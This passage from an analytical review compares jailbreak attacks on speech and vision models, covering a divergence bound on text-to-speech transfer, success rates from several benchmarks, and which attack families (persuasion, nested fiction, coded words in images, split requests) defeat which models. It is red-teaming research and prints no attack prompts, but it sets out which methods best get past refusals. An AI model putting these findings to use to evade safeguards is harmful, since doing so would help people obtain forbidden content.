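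The right-hand side reaches 1 when $d = 2$. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound tells us nothing at or above that divergence, which Chen and colleagues call the "curse line". The cut-off comes from Pinsker's inequality and has no special meaning for the model. *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV* (Canonne, 2022) discusses an alternative limit, $\sqrt{1 - e^{-d}}$, that always stays below 1, but it makes little practical difference here because it is already 0.93 at $d = 2$. The bound can stop guaranteeing that a jailbreak will carry over well before the curse line. If an attack succeeds 62% of the time in text, a limit of 0.62 allows it to fail completely in speech, and the bound reaches 0.62 at a divergence of 0.77.

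Nothing in the derivation is specific to sound. It would also apply to a typed request and a picture with the same meaning, if one model processed both. It doesn't cover a change of output, such as from writing a recipe to drawing a cake, because $f$ would then be a different function.

### Testing the bound on two models

Chen and colleagues estimated the divergence in the final layer of two open omni-models, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B (since succeeded by Qwen3-Omni) and InteractiveOmni. They used three automated text attacks. PAP rewrites a request using persuasion techniques, AutoDAN-Turbo discovers and combines strategies by itself, and ReNeLLM rewords the request and nests it inside another task. In the paper's examples, PAP uses an academic justification and AutoDAN-Turbo a fictional one, so both would count as role framing. A synthetic voice read the prompts aloud. The scores below are average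 StrongREJECT scores on 100 forbidden requests, and the bounds and gaps are calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Attack | Estimated divergence | Bound on the gap | Typed score | Spoken score | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | PAP | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | ReNeLLM | 3.33 | 1.29 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.26 |
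| InteractiveOmni | PAP | 3.40 | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| InteractiveOmni | AutoDAN-Turbo | 3.13 | 1.25 | 0.94 | 0.33 | 0.61 |
| InteractiveOmni | ReNeLLM | 3.37 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 0.21 | 0.47 |

No gap exceeds its bound, but only the first two rows could have shown a violation. PAP's gap is so close to its bound that, given rounding in the published figures, the true value could be above or below it.

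The bound predicts the size of the gap poorly. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the divergence for ReNeLLM is fifteen times that for AutoDAN-Turbo, yet the two attacks lose almost the same amount when spoken, and both lose 0.26 on average across the study's five models. ReNeLLM on Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and PAP on InteractiveOmni have nearly equal divergences, but the gap for PAP is almost twice as large. On InteractiveOmni, the attack with the smallest divergence has the largest gap, 0.61.

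The two smallest divergences still go with the two smallest gaps. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the losses also follow the order of the divergences when measured as a share of the typed score (11%, 28% and 42%). But the theorem concerns absolute differences, and the InteractiveOmni results do not follow the order of the divergences under the same calculation.

Chen and colleagues claim only that close alignment is sufficient for transfer. When a spoken attack does badly, they point out that the alignment was not close. ReNeLLM, for example, depends on layout and punctuation that a synthetic voice may drop or read inconsistently, so the spoken version may not have the same content. This is reasonable, but it means a failed attack with a large divergence can never be evidence against the theory.

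The gaps may also have less to do with safety than they seem to. On InteractiveOmni, keyword matching found no refusal phrase in 99–100% of answers to typed attacks and 92–96% of answers to spoken ones, yet the model's average scores fell by about half or more in speech. Keyword matching is crude, as Nguyen and colleagues showed, but such a large fall with so few extra refusals suggests that much of the lost success came from worse answers. The model may have misunderstood the long spoken prompts or answered them vaguely.

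### What the bound assumes

The theorem itself is sound. The doubtful part is whether the measured quantities are the ones that it requires.

Using scores instead of probabilities is a fairly minor problem. An average score of 0.36 could mean 36 complete successes in 100 attempts or 100 mediocre answers, but the second step of the derivation works for any quantity between 0 and 1. It therefore also covers an average score, as long as the internal state identifies the request equally well in both modalities.

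Estimating the divergence is harder. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier to tell spoken states from typed ones and calculated the divergence from its confidence. They first compressed each state to 15 numbers, because the method becomes unstable with more. Discarding information cannot raise a KL divergence, so even a perfect estimate from the compressed states would be a lower bound on the true value, whereas the theorem needs an upper bound. The true value may even be infinite, because the divergence is infinite whenever speech leads to states that text never produces. A typed prompt produces one exact list of numbers, and a recording will almost never produce the same list. The estimates are better understood as comparing coarser versions of the two distributions.

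The four large estimates may reflect a ceiling in the method, since they all lie between 3.13 and 3.40 despite covering two models and three quite different attacks. Once a classifier can separate nearly all the spoken states from the typed ones, the estimate depends mainly on how confident the classifier can become from a small sample. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) found that such classifiers usually work well for divergences below about 20, but traced their failures to limited samples. *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (2018) proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee from $N$ samples that a divergence is larger than about $\ln N$, which is 4.6 for 100 samples. The estimates above 3 are good evidence that speech and text look different inside the model, but the differences among them probably mean little.

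The theorem also requires that the state $z$ determine the whole answer. The paper's plots show the final layer's state for the last token of the prompt, and the final-layer divergences presumably describe the same state. A token is a word or part of one. That state determines only the first token of the answer. To produce the rest, the model also uses what its layers computed for earlier parts of the prompt. Two prompts that share this state could therefore lead to the same first token and then to quite different answers.

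Evidence from harmless questions makes this a practical concern. In *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Omni-7B the same reasoning questions in text and speech. Using a different measure of similarity, they found that the text and speech representations aligned in the middle layers, but the model's preference for the right answer diverged between the two formats in the last six layers. Of 1,000 questions, the model answered 233 correctly only in text and 107 correctly only in speech. Its accuracy was therefore 12.6 percentage points higher on text, but the format changed whether it answered correctly on 34% of the questions.

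Even with perfect measurements, a small divergence can guarantee only similar success rates, not that the attack succeeds on the same requests. The theorem compares the whole set of spoken states with the whole set of typed ones and ignores which recording belongs to which text. If the spoken version of request 1 led to the state of typed request 2, and vice versa, the divergence would still be 0.

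Chen and colleagues treat a chained system, which transcribes speech before a text model reads it, as the extreme case in which the divergence is 0 and transfer is certain. That holds only if the transcript matches the original prompt. When Hsu and colleagues had the same model answer from transcripts, it scored 59.2% on a general knowledge test, compared with 73.5% from the original text. Transcription errors and changes to question layout may both have contributed to the drop.

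### Refusals should transfer too

The bound limits the difference in both directions, and $f$ can describe any kind of answer. If a model gives unsafe answers to a share $\varepsilon$ of typed requests, the share for the same requests in speech is at most

$$\varepsilon + \sqrt{d/2}$$

Chen and colleagues also derive that the close alignment that lets a jailbreak carry over should let a refusal carry over. Their plain requests, read aloud without any attack, provide a simple test. On Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, the average StrongREJECT score was 0.02 in text and 0.04 in speech, and the estimated divergence could fall below 2. The mismatch account's simplest prediction, that plain spoken requests should get through, failed here. Speech may no longer be an unfamiliar input once the model has turned it into something close to text, or the developer may have included speech in the safety training.

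Refusals transferred less completely from text to speech by another measure, the share of answers without a refusal phrase, which rose from 2% for typed requests to 20% for spoken ones. The low scores suggest that most of the extra answers contained little of use to an attacker, but the model evidently refused spoken requests less consistently.

The guarantee is also much less useful to a defender than to an attacker. A typed attack that works 84% of the time still works most of the time if it loses ten percentage points in speech. A developer whose model gives unsafe answers to 2% of typed requests, and who wants to guarantee no more than 5% in speech, needs a divergence below 0.0018, which is less than a tenth of the smallest value in the table. Actual refusals may transfer far better than the guarantee implies, and experiments on refusal directions inside models examine this more directly.

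Refusals can hold up without the guarantee, as they did in InteractiveOmni. Its plain requests scored 0.07 in text and 0.09 in speech, although its estimated divergences for the three attacks were all above 3. In any model, an attacker can also change the sound of a request without changing its words. Chen and colleagues note that such attacks may push the spoken state away from the typed one, in which case a reliable refusal in text does not guarantee a refusal in speech.

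## Experiments with text and speech

The bound on spoken attacks predicts when a jailbreak should transfer from text to speech. Chen and colleagues also measured how much of an attack's success remains after the move to speech. They ran PAP, AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM on five models: Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a smaller Qwen2.5-Omni, Qwen3-Omni, InteractiveOmni and a 2025 preview of GPT-4o's audio model. The 100 forbidden requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set covering ten kinds of misuse. The table gives the average StrongREJECT scores for each model, and the drops are calculated from the published figures.

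| Attack | Typed | Read aloud | Fall | Fall without InteractiveOmni |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAP | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| ReNeLLM | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.21 |

Plain requests scored 0.04 typed and 0.05 spoken, so nearly all of the success comes from the attacks. On most models, PAP works almost as well spoken as typed. Its spoken score was between 0.74 and 0.82 on four of the five models, and on the smallest model it was slightly higher than the typed score. Most of PAP's average drop comes from InteractiveOmni. The other two attacks score much lower when spoken, even with that model excluded.

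Some of the loss in attack success may come from how the prompts were chosen rather than from speech itself. The attack programs revised prompts over many rounds to find one that worked in text, and the result was then read aloud. A prompt selected for success in one format tends to do worse after any change of format. A fairer test would run a separate search in speech with the same number of attempts.

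### Attacks designed for audio

Chen and colleagues conclude that text attacks read aloud work about as well as attacks designed for audio, and often better. They tested four attacks designed for audio. Speech-Specific Jailbreak, which splits a request between typed text and sound, and Dialogue Attack, which spreads it over a conversation between two voices, each averaged 0.62. VoiceJailbreak, which puts the request in a short spoken story, averaged 0.24. Speech Editing, which alters features such as accent, speed and background noise, averaged 0.23.

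PAP read aloud beats all four. AutoDAN-Turbo is level with the best two, and ReNeLLM is well behind them. The conclusion therefore holds for two of the three text attacks. It does not hold on InteractiveOmni, where Dialogue Attack scored 0.69 and the best read-aloud attack scored 0.35.

The comparison also depends on what input the attacker can send. The two stronger audio attacks need typed text along with the sound, and an attacker who can type would do better with a typed jailbreak. For a device that accepts only speech, the relevant audio attacks to compare against are VoiceJailbreak and Speech Editing. To simulate an attack on such a device, the researchers developed prompts on Qwen3-Omni, kept those that scored at least 0.75 on that model, and played them to the other four models. PAP prompts averaged 0.71, AutoDAN-Turbo 0.58 and ReNeLLM 0.48, while VoiceJailbreak and Speech Editing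 averaged 0.27 and 0.21 on the same four models.

That comparison favours the read-aloud attacks because it leaves out the requests on which they had already failed. But the researchers had more than 70 successful prompts for each attack, so the three averages would still be about 0.50, 0.41 and 0.34 even if every omitted request had scored zero. Reading a good text jailbreak aloud was clearly the stronger method against a device that accepts only audio input.

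### Attacks that depend on layout

ReNeLLM's score falls by 37% when its prompts are spoken instead of typed, compared with 30% for AutoDAN-Turbo and 15% for PAP. Chen and colleagues attribute this to its reliance on written formatting. ReNeLLM can present a request as computer code for the model to improve. Brackets, symbols and line breaks then separate the instructions from the material to work on, whereas a story or an academic excuse doesn't depend on such formatting. Without these marks, the model may treat the prompt as a general request to discuss code and respond with an explanation instead of the forbidden text.

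The explanation fits the two Qwen2.5-Omni models best. On the smaller one, ReNeLLM lost 58% of its score and AutoDAN-Turbo lost 20%. On Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o, the strongest models in the study, ReNeLLM lost slightly less than AutoDAN-Turbo. Chen and colleagues suggest that more capable models can reconstruct the structure from the sound. If so, an attack's dependence on layout protects models only until they become more capable.

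*AUDIOJAILBREAK* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025), by a separate team, provides better evidence. It examined GCG, a gradient-based attack that adds a string of odd characters to a request. On average, 7% of the string was punctuation, which the voice could not pronounce. A speech recognition program transcribed the rest with a word error rate of 49%. Unsurprisingly, GCG failed against a chained system.

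### A study in which reading aloud failed

Chen, Song and colleagues also reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the first study. (Their paper is easy to confuse with AJailBench, a benchmark other researchers published as *Audio Jailbreak*.) The team tested 50 forbidden requests with five text attacks: a nested fiction called DeepInception, a persona, a set of worked examples of harmful answers, translation into other languages, and GCG. On average, the attacks succeeded 42.7% of the time in text but 9.1% when a synthetic voice read them to models that process sound directly. In speech, every attack except GCG succeeded less often than the plain requests.

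Scoring is unlikely to explain the difference between the studies. Chen, Song and colleagues used a trained classifier instead of StrongREJECT, and the two methods produce rates that aren't comparable. But they applied the same classifier to text and speech, and the spoken attacks did badly even under a generous rule that counted an attack as successful if any of ten tries worked.

The models and the length of the recordings explain much more. The three models that process sound directly were Mini-Omni, Qwen2-Audio and SpeechGPT, all older than the omni-models in the other study. Some models of that generation accept at most 30 seconds of sound, but the recordings for the four attacks other than GCG averaged between 41 and 136 seconds. SpeechGPT turns sound into tokens and has a limit of 512 tokens, but the recordings needed between 1,175 and 4,082, roughly eight to ten times as many as the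 same words in text. In one case Qwen2-Audio answered a question from the worked example and ignored the real request that followed.

The chained system in the study serves as a control. The same four attacks worked on it, so the spoken words were intelligible, and the other models could not process them.

Newer models evidently cope with longer recordings. Chen and colleagues' printed examples of PAP and AutoDAN-Turbo prompts are about 110 and 200 words long, which would take roughly 45 and 80 seconds to read aloud. Both attacks worked well on Qwen3-Omni and GPT-4o. The two papers are therefore mostly compatible, since text attacks read aloud usually worked on models that could process the whole recording and failed on models that could not. The low success rates from 2025 don't show that current systems are safe, because the older models resisted these attacks only by failing to process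 the full recording.

### Twelve models under one test

*JALMBench* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a larger benchmark, can be used to check this explanation. It gave twelve models the same 246 forbidden requests in text and speech, both plain and inside four text attacks. GPT-4o judged the answers from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counted as a success. People checked 180 of these judgements and disagreed with three. The table shows success rates, in per cent, for plain requests and for the two attacks closest to role framing, which are the nested fiction and a persona.

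| Model | Plain, typed | Plain, spoken | Fiction, typed | Fiction, spoken | Persona, typed | Persona, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechGPT | 29.8 | 20.7 | 73.6 | 13.8 | 69.9 | 1.2 |
| SALMONN | 38.2 | 38.6 | 68.3 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9 | 7.3 | 62.2 | 28.9 | 27.6 | 26.0 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 | 58.9 | 10.6 | 35.4 | 25.2 | 11.4 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 24.8 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
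| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.1 | 5.7 | 15.0 | 31.7 | 12.2 | 72.4 |
| Average of all twelve | 17.0 | 21.5 | 36.8 | 21.8 | 33.2 | 22.8 |

Judging by the averages alone, role framing hardly transfers from text to speech. In text, the fictional framing raised the success rate of plain requests by 20 percentage points and the persona raised it by 16, but in speech each added about one point or less.

But the averages combine opposite results. On SpeechGPT and SALMONN, two of the earliest models, the fiction and persona attacks both worked in text but mostly failed in speech, much as Chen, Song and colleagues found. On LLaMA-Omni, plain spoken requests already succeeded more than half the time, and the framing lowered the success rate. On the two closed commercial models, which refused nearly all plain requests, both attacks worked better in speech than in text. Role framing therefore raised the spoken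 success rate most clearly on the models with the strongest refusals.

The persona succeeded on 12.2% of requests to Gemini when typed and on 72.4% when spoken, so it worked only in speech on at least 60.2% of requests. However, Peng and colleagues used a single persona prompt drawn at random from a large collection, and another one might have given quite different results.

Results from another of the four attacks support the explanation based on length. This attack places one, two or three worked examples before the request. Its average success rate in speech was 30.9% with one example, 18.9% with two and 10.6% with three. Recordings with three examples lasted 330 seconds on average. Not every model followed this pattern, and Gemini followed it least.

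Chen, Song and colleagues reported that a spoken fiction and a spoken persona were almost useless against models like Qwen2-Audio, but Peng and colleagues found success rates above 25% for both on Qwen2-Audio. Peng and colleagues used different requests, voices and judges, and possibly shorter prompts. The published results don't show which of these differences mattered.

The fourth attack, PAP, succeeded on 86.3% of requests in text and 90.4% in speech. The attacker had 40 differently worded versions of each request and needed only one to work. Both rates are so close to the maximum that the difference between them is weak evidence of whether speech makes persuasion easier or harder.

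### Whether refusals carry over

The plain requests in the same table test whether refusal transfers from text to speech. Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to about 7% of requests, whether typed or spoken. LLaMA-Omni did so for 9.6% of typed requests and 58.9% of spoken ones, as the mismatch account predicts for a model whose safety training was mostly in text. Spirit LM, which isn't in the table, gave harmful answers to 56.1% of typed requests but only 27.2% of spoken ones. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its generally poor performance with speech.

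They also argue that a model refuses more consistently if it turns sound into discrete tokens, as it does with text, and is trained on mixtures of the two. Their main example is GLM-4-Voice, with rates of 18.7% and 19.5%. This is weak evidence for a design rule, because Qwen2-Audio takes in sound as continuous numbers instead, and its two rates are just as close together.

### Closed voice models

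Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Now You Hear Me*, tested two closed models, GPT-4o Realtime and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and one open model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B. They compared a typed version of the same nested fiction with spoken versions in five delivery styles, such as authoritative or warm, and reported the most successful style. They used three sets of requests, and GPT-4o judged the answers.

On GPT-4o Realtime, the attack success rate rose from 40–44% in text to 55–67% in speech, depending on the set. On Gemini, it rose from 73–86% to 86–89%. On Qwen2.5-Omni, it fell on all three sets, from 93% to 86% on one. OpenAI and Google have since replaced both closed models.

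Yu and colleagues attribute the effect to the manner of speaking, and argue that models respond to confidence or warmth in a voice somewhat as people do. Their comparison of typed text with the best of five voices cannot establish this, because it changes both the modality and the delivery. Their second experiment tests delivery more directly by comparing an ordinary synthetic voice with the chosen styles. It used AdvWave, an attack that repeatedly revises a spoken prompt, and the styles raised attack success in eight of nine comparisons. But the program could keep the best-scoring style in each round, so some of the gain may come from having more options to choose from.

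In both JALMBench and the experiments by Yu and colleagues, the fiction succeeded more often as speech than as text, but the success rates differed widely. The typed version succeeded on 15.0% of requests to Gemini in JALMBench and on at least 73% in the experiments by Yu and colleagues. Differences in prompts, model versions and judging instructions could all contribute to this gap.

Chen and colleagues, by contrast, found no gain from speech on GPT-4o. PAP scored 0.75 typed and 0.74 spoken, and AutoDAN-Turbo and ReNeLLM scored 0.13 and 0.11 lower in speech. One plausible reason is that these attacks' programs had adapted the prompts to how the model responds to text. The nested fiction, however, is a fixed template that has been public since 2023. OpenAI and Google have had time to train their models to refuse it in writing, and that training may have covered speech less well, which would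 again fit the mismatch account.

### Ten open models without a text comparison

Feng and colleagues provide the most recent results, from May 2026. Their ten open models include Qwen3-Omni, Phi-4-multimodal and two sizes of Voxtral, a speech model from the French company Mistral. For the three attacks that change the words, another language model rewrote each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests once, to tell the tested model outright to set its rules aside ("literal"), to give it a role to play ("narrative framing") or to surround the request with harmless tasks ("content dilution"). The vocal and signal variations come from the acoustic and signal layers of their taxonomy. The right-hand column is calculated from the results for individual models.

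| Attack | Tries per request | Average success rate | Average without Voxtral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1 | 7.1% | 5.8% |
| Literal attack | 1 | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Narrative framing | 1 | 37.6% | 26.9% |
| Content dilution | 1 | 16.5% | 10.1% |
| Vocal variations | 20 | 45.8% | 42.4% |
| Signal variations | 20 | 22.3% | 19.9% |

The two Voxtral models were unusually vulnerable to persuasion. Without them, the literal attack was hardly more successful than a plain request. Narrative framing through role-play depended much less on those two models, and it succeeded more often than the plain request on nine of the ten models. On Qwen3-Omni, which refused every plain request, it succeeded 45% of the time. The exception was Audio Flamingo 3, where the plain request worked on 22% of attempts and the role-play on 5%.

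The rate for vocal variations isn't comparable with the four above it because it counts a success if any of 20 tries worked. Twenty independent tries with a 3% chance each would succeed at least once about as often, so the result doesn't show that changing the voice makes a single attempt more effective than a plain reading.

Peng and colleagues tested how single changes of voice affect the attack success rate. They varied the speaker's gender, the English accent and the text-to-speech program, and had six volunteers record the plain requests. The average rate stayed between 21.5% and 24.5%. Translating the requests into nine other languages lowered it to between 6.5% and 18.9%. Some models reacted more strongly. For example, Spirit LM's rate rose from 27% to about 40% with a British accent. An attacker who can try many voices may benefit from these differences between models, even though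 no voice is much better on average.

Feng and colleagues gave their models only audio, so their results can't show how much of a typed attack's success carries over to speech. They do show that role framing works in speech, and on newer models than most of the other studies used.

### Role framing, decomposition and euphemism in speech

Of these three strategies, only role framing has been properly compared in typed and spoken form. It transfers on models that can process the whole recording, but its success falls sharply on some open models and rises sharply on the closed ones. PAP's high scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because only some of its many forms of persuasion involve a persona, a fiction or a professional excuse. Not every story works on every model. VoiceJailbreak's short fictions, for example, scored only 0.06 on GPT-4o. The human recordings in JALMBench covered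 only plain requests, so the evidence for framed requests comes from synthetic voices. None of the five studies tested GPT-Live or other recent closed voice models.

None of the five studies tested decomposition by dividing a task into separate harmless questions and asking the same questions in text and aloud. The closest evidence comes from Speech-Specific Jailbreak and Dialogue Attack, which spread a request over several parts of the input. Speech-Specific Jailbreak averaged 0.62 in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. In JALMBench it succeeded on 45.4% of requests on average, with rates from 0.8% on SpeechGPT to 93.9% on Gemini. It needs both text and sound, so it can't be compared with a typed version, and the spoken part may not look harmless by itself. Dialogue Attack also relies on an additional typed instruction.

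Experiments with speech have tested euphemism only in combination with other strategies. ReNeLLM both rewords a request and nests it in another task, so its spoken score reflects both. AdvWave, the most successful attack in JALMBench, had an average success rate of 96.2%, including 91.1% on GPT-4o-Audio. The version that produced this average did not alter the sound wave. A language model revised the wording up to 30 times, under instructions that encouraged combining indirect terms and role-play, and a synthetic voice read out each attempt. Peng and colleagues nevertheless class AdvWave as an attack that originates in audio and cite it as evidence of weakness to manipulated sound. On the three models where they also tested a version that does alter the sound, the rewording version succeeded on 93.3% of requests and the sound-altering version on 81.2%.

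AdvWave is therefore good evidence that wording alone can defeat a speech model, but it doesn't show which part of the wording made the attack succeed. An experiment on euphemism would replace only the forbidden terms, leave out any story or persona, and present the reworded request as both text and speech, with the plain request as a control. None of the five studies includes such an experiment, so we don't know how well euphemism transfers from text to speech.

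## Experiments with images

Image input and image output need different experiments. When a model responds to an image in text, researchers can judge the response with the same tests they use for any text jailbreak. To judge a generated image, they must first decide what makes an image harmful, and studies have defined this in quite different ways.

### Putting the request in a picture

The most careful experiment on image input is *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (October 2026). It tested four published families of attack on five models, using 313 forbidden requests from the StrongREJECT collection. The first family shows the request as written words in a picture. The second shows the words in a coded form that the model has to decode. The third splits the request into smaller questions and places them among distracting pictures, and the fourth invents a visual scenario in which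 the request seems to belong. As controls, the researchers typed the plain request, once with no picture and once with an unrelated photograph. GPT-4o mini scored the answers using the StrongREJECT criteria, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as a success. The table shows success rates in per cent, with a range where the researchers tried two versions.

| Input | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B | GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking |
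|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, typed | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 6.7 | 8.6 |
| Plain request with unrelated photograph | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 10.9 |
| Words in a picture | 0 | 1 | 13 | 29 | 73 |
| Coded words in a picture | 81–83 | 0–2 | 41–90 | 95–96 | 39–78 |
| Request split among pictures | 28 | 32 | 29 | 60 | 84 |
| Visual scenario | 26 | 3 | 24 | 57 | 67 |

Plain requests rarely succeeded, and adding an unrelated photograph made little difference. Attack pictures raised success rates substantially on most models, but the typed text changed too. In the controls, the user typed the forbidden request, while in the attacks, the typed message was harmless and the request came through the picture.

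Comparing the first and third rows comes close to testing whether refusals transfer, because the text in the picture makes much the same request as the typed prompt. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted both forms. The highest score among GPT-4o's 312 judged answers was 0.011, so its results were not borderline. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking complied with 8.6% of the typed requests and 73% of the pictured ones, so most of its refusals did not transfer.

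Attacks using coded words succeeded against GPT-4o more than 80% of the time. The model could evidently decode the words, but it did not refuse requests that it refused in plain writing. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern with encoded text in 2023, and mismatched generalization explains both cases well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted the coded words and did worst against split requests, so the most successful attack family depends on the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced both models.

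### What in the picture matters?

Researchers who invent attacks usually also explain why they work, and their explanations conflict. One team thinks its split-request attack works because visual complexity distracts the model from the harm. Another thinks its visual scenario works because the picture fits the request. Comparing the two success rates cannot show which explanation is right, because the two kinds of picture differ in many other ways.

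The October 2026 study therefore kept the harmful instruction the same and changed only the pictures around it. The researchers measured how many separate regions a picture had, how much fine detail it contained, where its parts came from and how closely it related to the request. They attributed an effect to a property only if no other measured property changed.

One comparison met this standard. The split-request picture has twelve tiles, three with the harmful questions and nine with distractors. In one version, an image generator drew the nine distractors to suit the request. The researchers then reassigned these scenes so that each request appeared with scenes drawn for a different one. This changed only the match between scenes and request. The average amount of detail, the layout and the origin of the tiles stayed the same because the pool of scenes did. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the change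 lowered the success rate by 11.9 percentage points.

Most of the reassigned scenes (84%) came from a different category of harm, which might have caused the drop by itself. When the researchers swapped scenes only within a category, success still fell by 0.089. They could not exclude the possibility that a mismatched scene gave the model a second reason to refuse, because the swapped scenes still showed forbidden subjects. Refusals rose from about 50% to 64% of answers after the first swap, but both explanations predict this. The researchers describe a test with harmless generated scenes, which would help to separate the explanations, but they did not run it.

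The effect also appeared on only one model. None of the other four showed a statistically significant fall, and a smaller test of Qwen3-VL-8B with other requests found a fall of 0.06, which could easily be chance. On Gemma-3-4B, the type of distractor mattered in a different way:

| Distractor tiles | Qwen3-VL-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 19% | 73% |
| Unrelated photographs | 24% | 41% |
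| Scenes drawn for the request | 29% | 66% |

Attacks on Qwen3-VL-8B succeed more often as the distractors become more relevant, but on Gemma-3-4B meaningless noise works best. Relevance alone therefore cannot explain the results on both models.

A formatting detail had a bigger effect on Gemma-3-4B than the reassignment had on Qwen3-VL-8B. The original split-request attack surrounds its distractor photographs with white padding, and it succeeded 60% of the time. The researchers' own version used photographs from the same pool but squared them off to fill their tiles, and it succeeded 41% of the time. White pixels made up 84% of the picture in the original version and 33% in the researchers' version. The two versions also resized the photographs differently, so the 19-point gap may not be due to the padding and borders alone. Two teams implementing the same strategy could get results this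 far apart because of such formatting differences.

The first test of visual complexity, on Gemma-3-4B, had a design flaw. Success rose from 3% with one tile to 6% with four and 46% with twelve, but the tiles with the harmful questions came last, so only the twelve-tile picture contained them. The researchers noticed this and ran a new test that always showed the questions, with one, three or nine different distractor pictures. The success rates were 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%, which is good evidence that a greater variety of distractors doesn't help on that model. The effect of the number of tiles remains untested.

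Five of the study's thirteen main tests remained significant after correcting for the number of tests. The researchers drew a conclusion about a single property only from the reassignment, using the swap inside categories as a check. In the other tests, several properties changed together. For example, replacing noise with photographs changes the detail, the file size and the origin of the tiles. Most published explanations of image attacks rest on comparisons of this kind, which don't show whether the explanations are right.

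Blocked requests also complicate the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its service returned an error or an empty reply for all 313 requests with noise tiles, 42% of those with relevant scenes and 4% of those with unrelated photographs. Unrelated photographs succeeded more often than relevant scenes when every request is counted (32% to 22%), but less often when only requests that got a real reply are counted (33% to 38%). The ranking therefore depends on what Anthropic's systems blocked before the model answered, and outsiders can't see why those requests were blocked.

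### The same families on more models

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) compared eight attacks of this type on ten models. It tested optimised pixel patterns separately, on only one older model. A judge rated each answer for harmfulness, detail and how well it met the request, and an attack succeeded only if the answer reached a minimum on all three. The table shows success rates in per cent for four of the attacks, with averages calculated from the published figures for five closed and five open models.

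| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Average, closed models | Average, open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words in a picture | 4.2 | 15.8 | 4.2 | 12.5 | 39.0 |
| Coded words in a picture | 15.3 | 50.7 | 7.5 | 30.8 | 24.5 |
| Request split among pictures | 9.7 | 32.0 | 14.3 | 25.4 | 31.1 |
| Harm divided between text and picture | 5.1 | 30.6 | 0.5 | 17.4 | 27.9 |

Of the four attacks, plain words in a picture worked best on open models and worst on closed ones. Researchers published this attack in 2023, so companies had time to prepare for it. Jia and colleagues suggest that the open systems lack strong checks on text in pictures.

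Coded words show the opposite pattern, partly because a model has to be able to decode them. The attack succeeded on only 0.3% of requests to DeepSeek-VL2, an open model. Its answers averaged 1.19 on a scale from 1 to 5 for how well they met the request, well below the 2.27 of Claude Sonnet 4, which also resisted the attack. DeepSeek-VL2 probably did not understand the picture. As with the early speech models that could not process a long recording, a low success rate can mean that a model lacks an ability the next version may have.

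Both studies tested three of the same attacks on GPT-4o. Words in a picture succeeded 0% of the time in the October 2026 study and 9.7% of the time in the tests by Jia and colleagues. Split requests succeeded 28% and 23% of the time, and coded words 81–83% and 57%. The attacks rank in the same order in both studies, but the rates differ by up to 26 points because the studies used different requests and judges. The rankings are therefore more reliable than the exact rates. Newer models have replaced GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.

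In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) tested two Llama 4 models, GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o with three kinds of picture. One showed the request in words, another split the request's key words into separate parts of the picture, and a third supplied a single term that the typed question had left out. They also tested a typed version of each request for comparison. The researchers work for Enkrypt AI, which sells AI security.

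Typed requests seldom worked. On general harmful requests, the split-word attack succeeded against the Llama 4 models up to 40.8% of the time, compared with 9.1% for ordinary words in a picture. On specialised questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, these rates reached 89% and 75%. The other two models were much more resistant, with rates of at most 17–24% on the specialised questions. The paper later states that the split-word attack exceeded 70% on these questions "across all models", which contradicts its own results. The study therefore gives good evidence of a weakness in Llama 4, but not of one shared by all models.

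Only some of these attacks use one of the four strategies. Writing the request in a picture uses none of them, because it presents the plain request in another form. If it succeeds, refusals did not transfer. Encoding the words adds obfuscation. Splitting a request among pictures, or dividing the harm between the text and the picture, is decomposition if each part looks harmless. Some versions don't qualify, because the smaller questions can be openly harmful. Splitting a key word into pieces also resembles decomposition.

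The visual scenario comes closest to role framing. Leaving a term out of the typed question only resembles euphemism, because the forbidden thing is still named in the picture. None of the attacks uses visual similarity in the narrow sense, where a harmless object looks like a forbidden one. The evidence for that strategy comes from image generators.

### Alike to the eye, different in meaning

In *Metaphor-based Jailbreak Attacks on Text-to-Image Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three defences for an image generator: filtering the prompt, filtering the finished picture, and altering the generator itself so that it draws safer pictures.

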